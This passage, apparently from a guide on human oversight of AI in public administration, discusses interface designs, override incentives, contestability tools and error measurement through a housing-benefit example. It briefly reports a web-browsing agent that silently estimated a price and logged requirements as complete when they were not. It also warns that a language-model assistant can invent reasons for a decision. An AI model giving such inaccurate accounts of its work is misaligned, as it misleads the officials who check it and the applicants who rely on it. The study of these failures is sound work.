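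Judging first also does little to help someone who makes the same mistake as the tool. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through fictional medical emergencies using a display that delayed its recommendation. Participants switched to a wrong answer only twice after a wrong recommendation appeared, but in 26 cases they had already chosen a wrong answer. In 31 of 102 decisions, they answered and moved on before the wrong recommendation appeared, so some of the protection came from not using the tool.

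### Requests, pauses and compulsory questions

An authority can also hide the output until the official asks for it, or delay showing it. Researchers call such measures "cognitive forcing functions" because they interrupt quick, habitual judgments.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing measures with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing measures, others had to click a button to see them, answer the question themselves first, or wait 30 seconds. Results for the three measures did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

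| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing measures reduced the damage from wrong suggestions, but people without any AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the averages, people with a forcing measure did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%). This could be chance, but it would also be consistent with a higher false override rate.

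A 30-second wait on each case would add 20 minutes to the day of an official who decides 40 cases. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex, although they did not trust or like them significantly less. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An authority that relies only on staff preferences may therefore choose a bad screen.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that the forcing measures helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than other participants in getting the whole answer right. Both groups became much better at spotting a misidentified ingredient.

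Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that such measures can worsen automation bias. The results may differ because people can check an ingredient against a photo but cannot check a prediction of violence in the same way.

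A compulsory question helps only if the official cannot answer it out of habit. She will soon click through "Have you checked the file?" without thinking, but to answer "Which March payments are not regular income, and which document shows this?", she has to look for the letter. Doctors sometimes have to name an alternative before they accept a diagnosis, a practice that *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists among the origins of these measures. The paper also warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance, so an agency should use such questions sparingly.

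### Agreeing and overriding

The Home Office uses the IPIC tool to recommend immigration cases for actions such as detention or removal. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises a complaint that the campaign group Privacy International filed in August 2025. According to the group, caseworkers must give reasons when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have more time to revise a rejection than an acceptance. The Home Office has told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. Both accounts can be true, because accepting a recommendation may be quicker even when staff are free to reject it.

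A reasons box that is required only for overrides can discourage an official from overriding recommendations she thinks are probably wrong. Suppose she considers a wrong refusal and a wrong grant equally bad, at 10 points of harm each, and thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p. The expected harm is 10p if she accepts it and 10(1 − p) if she overrides it, so she overrides when p is above 50%. If she must write reasons for an override, and counts that work as 2 points, the total for overriding rises to 10(1 − p) + 2, and she overrides only when p is above 60%. If she must also write equally long reasons for agreeing, the 2 points are added to both options and the threshold returns to 50%.

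Fear of blame also discourages overrides. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker, such as a judge, who bears an extra personal penalty if she departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. In the model, this penalty makes her follow recommendations more often. If it adds another 10 points in the benefits example, the threshold rises to about 67% even without a reasons box. Equal paperwork does not remove this penalty, which depends on how managers treat mistakes.

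Some medical software deliberately asks for reasons for only one of two choices. In the pilot trial *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for certain respiratory infections were prompted to write a justification that would appear in the patient's record. If they cancelled the prescription, they did not need one. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, which describes the design of a larger trial, explains that the prompt also signals that prescribing is not recommended. The pilot found no significant effect, but the larger trial reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, according to the review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. The method is sensible here because guidelines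 already advise against those prescriptions. An agency that demands reasons only for overrides likewise discourages its officials from correcting the system.

If reasons are required for both choices, busy officials will paste "I agree with the recommendation" into every file. Short, specific fields, such as the amount counted as income and the document that supports it, would work better and give counsel something to examine. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International complain that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons.

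A choice between "accept" and "reject" is often too crude. The benefits official may agree with everything except the €1,800, so she should be able to remove that payment and let the tool recalculate. Privacy International reports that another Home Office tool, used to review the GPS tagging of migrants, only lets reviewers accept or reject its recommendation. However, an official who has corrected one figure may become less careful about the others.

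Sometimes an official can tell that an output is unreliable but cannot correct it, for example because nothing in the file explains a large deposit. She then needs a way to pass the case to a colleague, who would ask the applicant about the deposit and decide without seeing the first output. She would probably rarely use this option if cases she passed on counted against her daily target.

### Sending difficult cases to closer review

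An authority can give officials more time for cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong. A conflict between documents can be a better sign of error than the tool's confidence, which would probably have been high in the back-payment case. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that hands a case to a person when income records conflict with the income declared. The housing applicant declared €900, so this rule would have picked out her file.

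Routing can also let more errors through if it misses most of them. Suppose a tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and officials who treat every case alike catch half of them, so 20 get through. The agency then sends 100 cases to closer review, where officials catch 90% of errors, but they check the other 900 less carefully and catch only 20%. If the 100 cases contain 30 of the errors, 11 get through in total. If they contain only 10, 25 get through, more than the original 20. The agency therefore needs to keep checking some of the ordinary cases carefully.

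A tool could also withhold its recommendation in the cases it sends for closer review, so that the official has to start from the file. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studied a tool that gave advice on only six of eight tasks, but the advice was always correct, so the experiment cannot show whether withholding advice prevents errors.

### A second official

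The EDPS describes two ways to organise a second review. In a sequential review, one official decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel review, both assess the case without knowing each other's answer. The AI Act similarly requires two people to verify certain biometric matches separately.

Reviewing in sequence is often cheaper, and it lets the second official examine her colleague's reasoning. But once she sees the first decision, her opinion is no longer independent. Suppose each official misses 30% of the tool's errors. If they work separately and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of the errors get past both. If the second official always follows the first, 30% get past both, and the agency pays for a second review that catches no additional errors.

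She may also overestimate the evidence. The tool and a colleague both give the monthly income as €2,700, which looks like two sources, but the colleague may have copied the figure from the tool. Each official may assume the other has opened the letter.

Two officials who review a case in parallel can still make the same mistake. If neither knows the rule on back pay, both will probably get the case wrong. The tool's output can also mislead both of them, so at least one should record a judgment before seeing it. The agency must decide in advance who resolves disagreements. If the tool's recommendation prevails whenever the two officials differ, the second review makes it harder to override the tool.

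### What overseers need from their work

Even good controls depend on officials who keep paying attention. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with twelve people who had graded university tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for two exercises with 41 answers each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing the results, which they found inefficient and frustrating. In groups of three, the participants then designed better screens on paper.

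The researchers identified four requirements. Participants wanted to understand their role and responsibilities, to know how the AI reached its grades and where it was weak, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues and the AI. Some wanted the AI to appear as a colleague or a penguin, but the researchers warn that a human-like appearance may increase bias.

Faas and colleagues developed these findings into twelve design considerations. The most relevant for public authorities are a clear role, a manageable workload, some choice of method, feedback on the effect of corrections, and a connection with the people affected. Participants found it meaningful, for example, to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. A benefits screen could similarly group applicants whom the tool places just above the income limit.

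Two groups removed the buttons for accepting or rejecting individual grades and kept only a button for finishing the task. They thought that a button on every test would tempt them to grade everything again, which they saw as slipping back into their old job. Removing the buttons makes sense for a supervisor who monitors thousands of outputs, but an official who signs individual refusals has to examine each case, so her legal duty is close to that old job.

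In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on how the assistant had behaved. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

In week nine, the researchers made it possible for tutors to filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Tutors valued the filter and the sharing page most.

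The changes could not fix two problems. Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant did not keep changing in response to them. They also had no shared standard for how it should behave, and one tutor noticed calling something a problem in one chat and judging the same thing the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to set that standard, because an interface can only display it. The tutors used the new screens for only about three weeks, and the study examined their experience of the work, not how many errors they found.

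A benefits agency could easily have officials who correct the same back-payment error every week because nobody repairs the tool, and who also disagree about what counts as hardship. Adding a progress bar will not convince them that their work matters if the error keeps recurring. They need guidance from the agency on what counts as hardship.

### Tools that carry out many steps

An AI agent can carry out a series of steps. In a benefits case, it might retrieve the bank statement, extract the deposits, calculate the income and draft the notice. The official can usually read a log of what it did, but the log may be long.

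Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a technology company. In the first study, participants used the ordinary log. One task was to calculate what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts produced a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

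The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the kinds of summary, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

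For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log and compared this new interface with the ordinary one. When participants correctly recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful difference. The published figures imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

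When participants mistook a wrong answer for a correct one, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that green ticks contributed, because the interface ticked any requirement the agent had logged as complete, even if the log was wrong. With so few participants, all these figures are uncertain. The agent ran on GPT-5. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may be no easier to spot.

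Listing assumptions still seems worthwhile for the housing supplement. The entry "Assumption: both March deposits are regular income" would point the official to the error, which a green tick beside "monthly income calculated" would hide. However, a tool with no rule for one-off payments may not list this assumption at all.

### The back-payment case, screen by screen

A benefits agency could combine several of these measures in one sequence:

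1. **A notice of conflict.** The tool finds that the declared income differs from its own calculation and sends the case to closer review. The official sees that there is a conflict, but not the tool's figure or recommendation.
2. **The file.** The screen displays the application form, the bank statement and the employer's letter. The official must mark which March payments count as monthly income and link a document to each one she excludes. She counts the €900, excludes the €1,800 and links the letter.
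3. **The comparison.** Her €900 now appears beside the tool's €2,700, together with both deposits, the tool's assumption that they are regular income, and the rule on one-off back payments.
4. **The decision.** She can keep her figure, adopt the tool's, change individual payments or return the case for fresh examination. Keeping her figure and adopting the tool's take the same number of clicks and require the same short reasons. She keeps €900, and the system carries it through to the notice and the payment.
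5. **The follow-up.** Her correction goes to the person responsible for the tool, who tells her what has happened as a result. If she had refused the supplement, a second official would have entered an income figure before seeing hers.

The sequence can still fail. If she overlooks the letter on the second screen and enters €2,700, the comparison will show that she and the tool agree. The error could then be caught before the refusal goes out only through the stated assumption or by the second official. If the applicant had left the income field blank, there would have been no conflict to trigger a closer review of her case.

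The extra steps also take time, so an agency might reserve the second official for refusals, as in this example. But if a refusal requires more work than a grant, officials have a reason to grant doubtful applications. An agency may accept this because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, but it should make that choice deliberately.

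## Tools for concerned persons and their counsel

A better screen for officials does not help the housing applicant after she has been refused. She can explain the €1,800 but may not know that the scheme excludes back pay. To win her objection, she needs a ground of challenge, a reason that obliges the agency to change its decision.

A social counsellor or lawyer usually knows the benefit rules but has to learn the facts from the client. They may also have seen three other clients with back pay that month, so they could be the first person outside the agency to suspect a fault in the tool.

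Researchers who design for these people use the term "contestability". Alfrink and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable AI by Design*, define contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its lifecycle. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) similarly describes designing for error correction and criticism from the outset. An objection form alone would not be enough, because the applicant could use it to challenge her own refusal but not the missing rule that led to it.

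Contesting a decision differs from "recourse", which means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better result. Advising someone who earns €900 to earn less would be absurd, and if she simply applied again in April, she would probably lose the money for March.

### What people want to know after a warning

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, most of them in the Netherlands or Spain. The case study was a tool designed for the city of Amsterdam. When someone reports an address, the tool estimates the probability of an illegal holiday rental, and officials decide whether to investigate. The city had not started using it by January 2024.

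Participants read an invented letter that appeared to come from their own city. It warned them about an illegal rental, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750 and the use of AI, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then received an information sheet that described the tool's data, model and workflow and listed the factors behind the result, including "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5".

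Everyone first wanted to know why the tool had picked them out, and they could not tell from the list of factors. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant complained. Participants needed to work out which situation they were in. A host who had broken the rules might accept the warning, and one with a licence could send a copy. Someone who had never rented out the property would find that hard to prove, and some participants began to question the tool itself only in this situation.

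Participants' interest in how the tool worked depended on what they knew about AI. Those who knew little were mostly uninterested because they did not see how they could use the information. Those with some technical background wanted to know about the data so they could ask about bias and privacy. Only people with experience in AI fairness wanted to challenge matters such as the weights or the development process. However, some participants noticed problems only after reading the information sheet, and a few said they would not have read it outside the interview. An authority should therefore put the reasons for the individual decision first and make the technical detail easy to find for those who want it.

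Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, who could deal with unclear situations and change the result. Many also wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They thought a group could more realistically challenge the tool itself, since its members could compare cases and find repeated errors.

Many participants resented having to correct the tool's mistakes at all. One suggested that the city contact residents and discuss the reasons with them before sending a warning, which is close to the right to be heard in administrative law. The penalty was hypothetical and every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so the interviews probably understate how much help a benefits applicant in difficulty would need.

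### An interface for social counsellors

Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, worked with social counsellors to design an interface that would help them understand and contest the results of a welfare-fraud detection system. The researchers first analysed what information counsellors needed, then derived requirements for the interface, and finally designed and evaluated rough and detailed versions.

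Counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the system's predictions. Procedure matters because even an applicant with conclusive evidence can lose if her counsellor misses the deadline. With an exploration tool, counsellors in the housing case could remove the €1,800 and see whether the result changed. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and designed with their emotional effect on clients in mind.

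Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help counsellors identify reasons to contest a decision and discuss it with the client. Conversational explanations let counsellors ask questions in whatever order they needed. Human intervention remained crucial, since a challenge involves the client, the counsellor and the agency. These findings concern how counsellors work and what they find useful, so researchers would have to compare real cases with and without such an interface to learn whether it leads to more successful objections. They should also check whether it helps counsellors recognise correct decisions, because a hopeless objection wastes the client's time and raises false hopes.

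Earlier research in Vienna supports using conversation to explain algorithms. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, summarises a study in which 30 people received explanations of an Austrian algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment. The explanations took the form of text, dialogue or interactive controls. Participants welcomed the dialogue, whereas those given text sometimes forgot what they had read or could not apply it.

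In another study, 24 people without technical knowledge had half an hour to ask about either that algorithm or a health wristband. Many of their questions were about matters that technical explanations omit, such as why an authority wanted the system and how it would affect personal relations. When the researchers gave them a list of technical questions, the participants found relevant ones they had not thought of. *Better Together?* (2024) reports a study in which 43 participants decided whether an authority should adopt an employment algorithm, using 36 ready-made questions and answers about the system's data, technical details, use and context. A benefits agency could likewise offer a few starting questions, such as "Which payments did you count?" and "Who looked at my file?"

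### Staying with the person

*Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024) examined how people challenge decisions about land and housing around Chennai, India, and Boston, United States. Neither setting used algorithms. In the Chennai area, members of the Irula, an Indigenous community, needed a land deed before they could build a house, and applying for one took years. Coordinators and a lawyer from a non-governmental organisation helped them with the documents.

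The study found that people needed clear information about decisions to contest them, but that this information was not enough. They could contest decisions largely because intermediaries such as lawyers and charity workers did a great deal of open-ended work for them. The researchers call this work "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer, who used it to include solidarity with patients and practical help, such as financial support, as well as medical care. The helper tries to learn from the person and keeps working until that person, not the helper, considers the task finished.

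For the housing applicant, advice might end when her counsellor posts the objection. Accompaniment would also include chasing the agency for a reply, asking the landlord to wait for the rent, and checking that the money arrives. An interface can support some of this work with reminders and a case status that stays open until the applicant confirms payment, but it cannot replace the counsellor.

One of the researchers, Karusala, told Harvard's engineering school that designers should focus less on explaining denials and more on preventing them. In borderline cases, a tool should ask for more information or call in a human reviewer. But the benefits tool would not have treated the housing applicant as borderline, because its figure put her €1,500 over the limit.

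### What the applicant and counsel should see

The following elements could appear in a letter, on a web page or in a counsellor's interface:

| Element | Content in the back-payment case |
|---|---|
| Data used | The March deposits of €900 and €1,800, each with a way to report an error and add a document |
| Rule applied | The €1,200 limit and the exclusion of one-off back payments |
| Roles of the tool and the official | "The tool calculated €2,700. The official adopted this figure unchanged." |
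| Possible grounds of challenge | A payment that should not count, a document the official did not consider, no chance to comment |
| Deadline and contacts | The last date for an objection, where to send it, and free advice nearby |
| Questions in ordinary language | "What happens if this payment was for last year?" |
| Export | One dated file with all of the above, for counsel and the court |

Concerned persons and their counsel need to see the data and the rule together. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita et al., 2025), based on interviews with 14 experts, distinguishes explanations of how a result came about from justifications, which give the norm that makes it right. Theodorou similarly argues that contesting a decision means assessing whether the decision and its explanation are permissible under the organisation's rules. A legally informed explanation would therefore follow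 the same legal steps as a good screen for officials, so that counsel can see which step to challenge.

The text of the rule must come from the scheme itself. If software generated this part of the page from the tool's own logic, the page would state the €1,200 limit and omit the exclusion of back pay, because the tool has no such rule. The applicant would then see an explanation that matched the decision, even though the decision was wrong.

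A button for correcting data can also mislead her. She might report that the €1,800 was back pay, assume that this counts as an objection, and miss the deadline for objecting. The page should ask whether she also wants to object, and confirm the date if she does.

The entry about the official should come from records of what happened in the applicant's case, because a sentence like "An official carefully reviewed your application" is worthless if it appears in every decision letter. An entry like "There is no record that anyone opened the employer's letter" would be very useful to counsel, and an agency may be reluctant to include it for that reason.

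An agency that lists the grounds for challenging its decisions may leave out the strongest grounds, because the list helps people dispute those decisions. An independent advice organisation could write the list instead. One participant in a study by Yurrita and colleagues wanted help from someone "equally informed but who did not build the system". Whoever writes the list, applicants also need room to describe a problem that is not on it.

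The page can change if the agency corrects the income figure or the provider updates the tool. Without the export, counsel may then be unable to show what the official saw. The exported file should preserve the data, output and rules as they stood on the day of the refusal, along with any answers the applicant later received from an automated assistant.

### Counterfactuals as grounds for challenge

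Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual, such as "the decision would have been different without this deposit", helps people contest a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals in 2017 partly to help people do this. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations can expose errors when they conflict with human intuition. For example, if a bank's model favours applicants who ask for larger loans, an applicant has some reason to suspect a mistake.

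Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reply that such a conflict is too weak to overturn a decision. They distinguish two kinds of error that would suffice. A decision is "normatively" contestable if it gets the underlying fact wrong, for instance by failing a student for cheating when she did not cheat. It is "epistemically" contestable if it departs from what accurate data about the person warrant. Suppose a bank approves loans when the probability of repayment is above a threshold τ, and p(x) is the true probability for someone with data x. If p(x) > τ, refusing her a loan is epistemically wrong, even if she later loses her job and cannot repay.

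A counterfactual identifies someone with very similar data who would have received the opposite result. If the two people should be treated alike, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the error may be in the other person's result. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other common methods: LIME, which estimates the local influence of each factor, and Anchors, which finds conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes. Even if the user is right that similar cases should be treated alike, these methods show only that the model makes an error somewhere among those cases, and most models make some errors. The user may also be wrong, since a bank can have a good legal reason to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

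The income limit for the housing supplement is a similar case. Counterfactual methods usually look for a small change that reverses the result. If the benefits tool uses a single income figure, the counterfactual will be an income just under €1,200, which only repeats the rule. If the tool treats the deposits separately, the smallest change is to reduce the second from €1,800 to just under €300, because the first already accounts for €900. Changing only the first deposit cannot help, since the second alone exceeds the limit. "You would have qualified if the second deposit had been below €300" sounds odd, but it directs the applicant to the back payment.

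The counterfactual does not prove that the refusal was wrong. A neighbour who earned €900 in one regular job and €1,800 in another would receive the same counterfactual, and his refusal would be correct. The employer's letter distinguishes the two cases.

Counterfactuals are therefore useful only for helping people decide what evidence to look for. This is compatible with the criticism, since Freiesleben and colleagues accept that errors in the neighbourhood can be a starting point for a challenge. They also propose "what-if access", which lets people enter alternative data and see the model's result. Each query is in effect a counterfactual that the person chooses. The applicant could enter €900 and see an approval. If she can also prove that €900 is the correct figure, the agency must either change the decision or admit that it does not trust its own tool.

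Incorrect data are one of three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to overturn a decision. Another is overruling evidence, which is relevant information that the model did not use. The employer's letter could belong to either category, depending on the tool's input. If the input is "monthly income", €2,700 is wrong. If it is "deposits in March", the data are correct and the letter is overruling evidence. An agency that lets people correct only the recorded data would help her only in the first case, so it must also accept documents that the tool cannot process.

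Overruling evidence is often difficult to assess because there is no model for how much a new fact should change a person's estimated chance of repaying a loan. Such evidence is easier to assess in the housing case, where the scheme's rules determine how back pay counts.

The third kind is "predictive multiplicity", where equally well-supported models disagree about the same person. Suppose a fraud unit could have chosen any of 100 such models, and 70 would flag a claimant while 30 would not. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This figure describes the choice of model, not the probability that the flag she received is wrong, but it is still a good reason for an official to investigate before relying on the flag. Predictive multiplicity would not help the housing applicant, because every version of a tool that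 adds up all deposits arrives at €2,700.

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all this evidence where it grants a right to contest, and standard explanation methods alone are not enough. This is an ambitious reading, since the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual might be sufficient. But the back-payment case supports their argument as a matter of design, because the applicant needs the deposits and a way to submit the letter more than a counterfactual.

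### Fraud, privacy and distress

Disclosure can help people cheat, a concern that also came up in the interviews by Schmude and colleagues. The risk depends on what the authority discloses. The income limit is public, and the applicant gains no unfair advantage from seeing her own deposits. The weights in a fraud model are more sensitive. A host who knows them cannot easily move an apartment to another street, but can rewrite a property description that raises the score. Unlimited what-if access would also let someone test values until the flag disappeared. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a limited set of relevant inputs, and an agency could also require a document to support each change. The risk of cheating does not justify withholding the facts on which the authority bases an accusation.

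Making it easier to object may also bring in more objections than an agency can handle. If hundreds of people with back pay object in the same month, the agency would do better to fix the tool and reopen the affected cases than to answer each person separately.

Some disclosures affect other people's privacy. The holiday-rental sheet revealed whether the report was anonymous, and in a small building further details could identify the neighbour who made it. A benefits file may include a partner's earnings or a child's illness. The export should therefore have a version that omits other people's data where the challenge does not depend on it. Similar care is needed when groups compare cases to find repeated errors.

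A notice about suspected fraud can be frightening even if it is wrong. Gilman (2026) writes in *Code and Consequences* that fraud-detection algorithms have led agencies to falsely accuse thousands of people, with consequences that include bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma. In the Vienna study with 30 participants, people who felt more personally affected by the algorithm tended to respond more emotionally, for example by empathising with others. "We need to check two payments" is kinder and more informative than "Your fraud risk is 82%". The notice must still state the deadline and the possible penalty clearly, because someone who does not realise how serious the matter is may not seek help.

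### Unequal help and unreliable explanations

A good interface for counsellors helps only people who reach a counsellor. Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues said their willingness to get legal advice depended on the effort involved and the size of the penalty. Those who knew most about AI fairness saw more grounds for a challenge. An authority that publishes only technical information will mainly help people who already have an advantage. The letter itself should state the essential facts and the deadline in plain language, and people should be able to object on paper or by telephone. Yurrita and colleagues also suggest that public authorities could fund groups of affected people, provided the groups remain independent. The same condition should apply to advice centres.

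Language models could make explanations easier to understand and available at any hour, but they can give reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. The applicant might ask an assistant why the agency refused her and read that her application form was incomplete. She could then spend most of the month collecting documents about the wrong problem and file an objection that does not mention the €1,800.

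To reduce this risk, the agency can take the figures, the rule and the official's action from the case record and let the model only rephrase them. The original entries should remain visible beside the model's text so that counsel can compare them. If the record contains no reason for the decision, the assistant should tell the applicant so and refer her to an official. It should not invent a reason, even a plausible one, because she would then prepare her objection to a reason the agency never had.

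## How to measure whether oversight works

An agency that gives its officials a better interface still has to check whether fewer people receive wrong decisions. It can't tell this from the number of errors officials catch, because officials also override correct outputs.

### Errors corrected and errors added

The agency therefore needs both the hit rate (H), for the tool's wrong outputs, and the false override rate (F), for its correct ones.

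Suppose a tool gives 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Officials override 60% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. They correct 300 errors and miss 200, but they also add 380 errors by overriding 4% of the 9,500 correct recommendations. This leaves 580 wrong decisions, 80 more than if the agency had simply followed the tool. The total would be higher if officials sometimes replaced a wrong output with another wrong one.

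Review reduces the number of errors only if F, the share of correct outputs that officials wrongly change, is below H × (wrong outputs ÷ correct outputs), where H is the share of wrong outputs they correct. If H is 60% and 500 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the break-even value of F is 0.6 × 500 ÷ 9,500, or about 3.2%. If only 100 outputs are wrong, it falls to about 0.6%. Officials with an H of 60% and an F of 4% would then correct 60 errors, miss 40 and add 396, leaving 436 errors where the tool alone would have left 100. An agency that replaces its tool with a more accurate one therefore has to measure its officials' performance again, even if they work as before.

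Errors also differ in seriousness. Someone wrongly refused may lose their home, while a wrong grant may cost the agency a few hundred euros. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore judge oversight by how far it reduces both the likelihood and the severity of harm. In the example with 500 wrong outputs, review corrects 300 errors and adds 380, so it does more good than harm if the average corrected error is more than about 1.27 times as serious as the average added one.

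### Ability and readiness to override

An official can have a low hit rate because she cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones, or because she can but hesitates to override them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that she feels some degree of suspicion about each output and overrides it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but there is overlap, since some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If she lowers her threshold, both her hit rate (H) and her false-alarm rate (F) therefore rise.

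Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose this theory as a framework for studying human oversight. They call the ability to detect errors "sensitivity" and the tendency to report them, given the same evidence, "response bias". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

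d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An official who cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones has a sensitivity d′ of 0. A positive c means she is reluctant to override, and a negative c means she overrides readily. The officials in the example have a d′ of 2.0 and a c of 0.75.

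The table compares them with two invented groups who have the same ability but a different threshold, again with 500 wrong outputs in 10,000. In the last column, each missed error counts as five points of harm and each false override as one.

| Officials | H | F | Errors left | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | 0% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Quick to override (c = 0) | 84.1% | 15.9% | about 1,590 | about 1,900 |
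| As in the example (c = 0.75) | 60% | 4% | 580 | 1,380 |
| Slow to override (c = 1.47) | 31.8% | 0.67% | about 405 | about 1,770 |

The slowest group leaves the fewest errors, although it misses two thirds of the tool's mistakes. If missed errors count five times as much as wrongful overrides, the officials in the example do best. The best threshold depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If both kinds do equal harm, an official should override only when what she sees in the file is at least 19 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one (9,500 right outputs ÷ 500 wrong ones). If missed errors count five times as much, 3.8 times is enough. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a related result by modelling people who take advice from an AI. They should lean towards accepting the advice if the AI is more accurate than they are, and towards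 neither accepting nor rejecting it if the two are about equally accurate.

However, giving all missed errors the same weight is crude. An official who overrides a correct recommendation to grant the housing supplement wrongly refuses the applicant, which is just as bad for the applicant as a wrong refusal proposed by the tool. An agency should therefore count wrong refusals and wrong grants separately for both rates.

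The distinction between ability and readiness helps an agency choose a remedy. Removing a reasons box that applies only to overrides makes officials readier to override but does not help them recognise an error. If d′ is low, Gaube and colleagues suggest asking whether the official had the relevant information available, noticed it and interpreted it correctly. In the back-payment case, the agency would need to ask applicants more questions if the employer's letter was missing from the file, change the screen if the official overlooked the letter, and train its staff if she read it without knowing the rule.

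These measures have limits. The usual d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among right ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this assumption with 31 airport security officers. When the researchers told the officers to reject bags more readily, their d′ fell, though their ability had presumably not changed. A likely reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, and the same is surely true of a benefits tool's errors. Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting a second measure as well:

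dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)], with s = 0.5

The three groups in the table would score 1.9, 1.4 and 1.0 on this measure, so they would no longer look equally able. The value of s comes from X-ray images and may not fit benefit files. An agency should always publish H and F, so that readers do not depend on the choice of formula.

Small tests can also leave d′ without a usable value. If an official catches all ten errors, for example, z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one case, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

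These measurements require someone to decide which outputs were wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness, such as the 80% threshold in the recruitment case. Some unfairness is visible only across many cases, so an official who sees one file at a time cannot fairly be blamed for missing it.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

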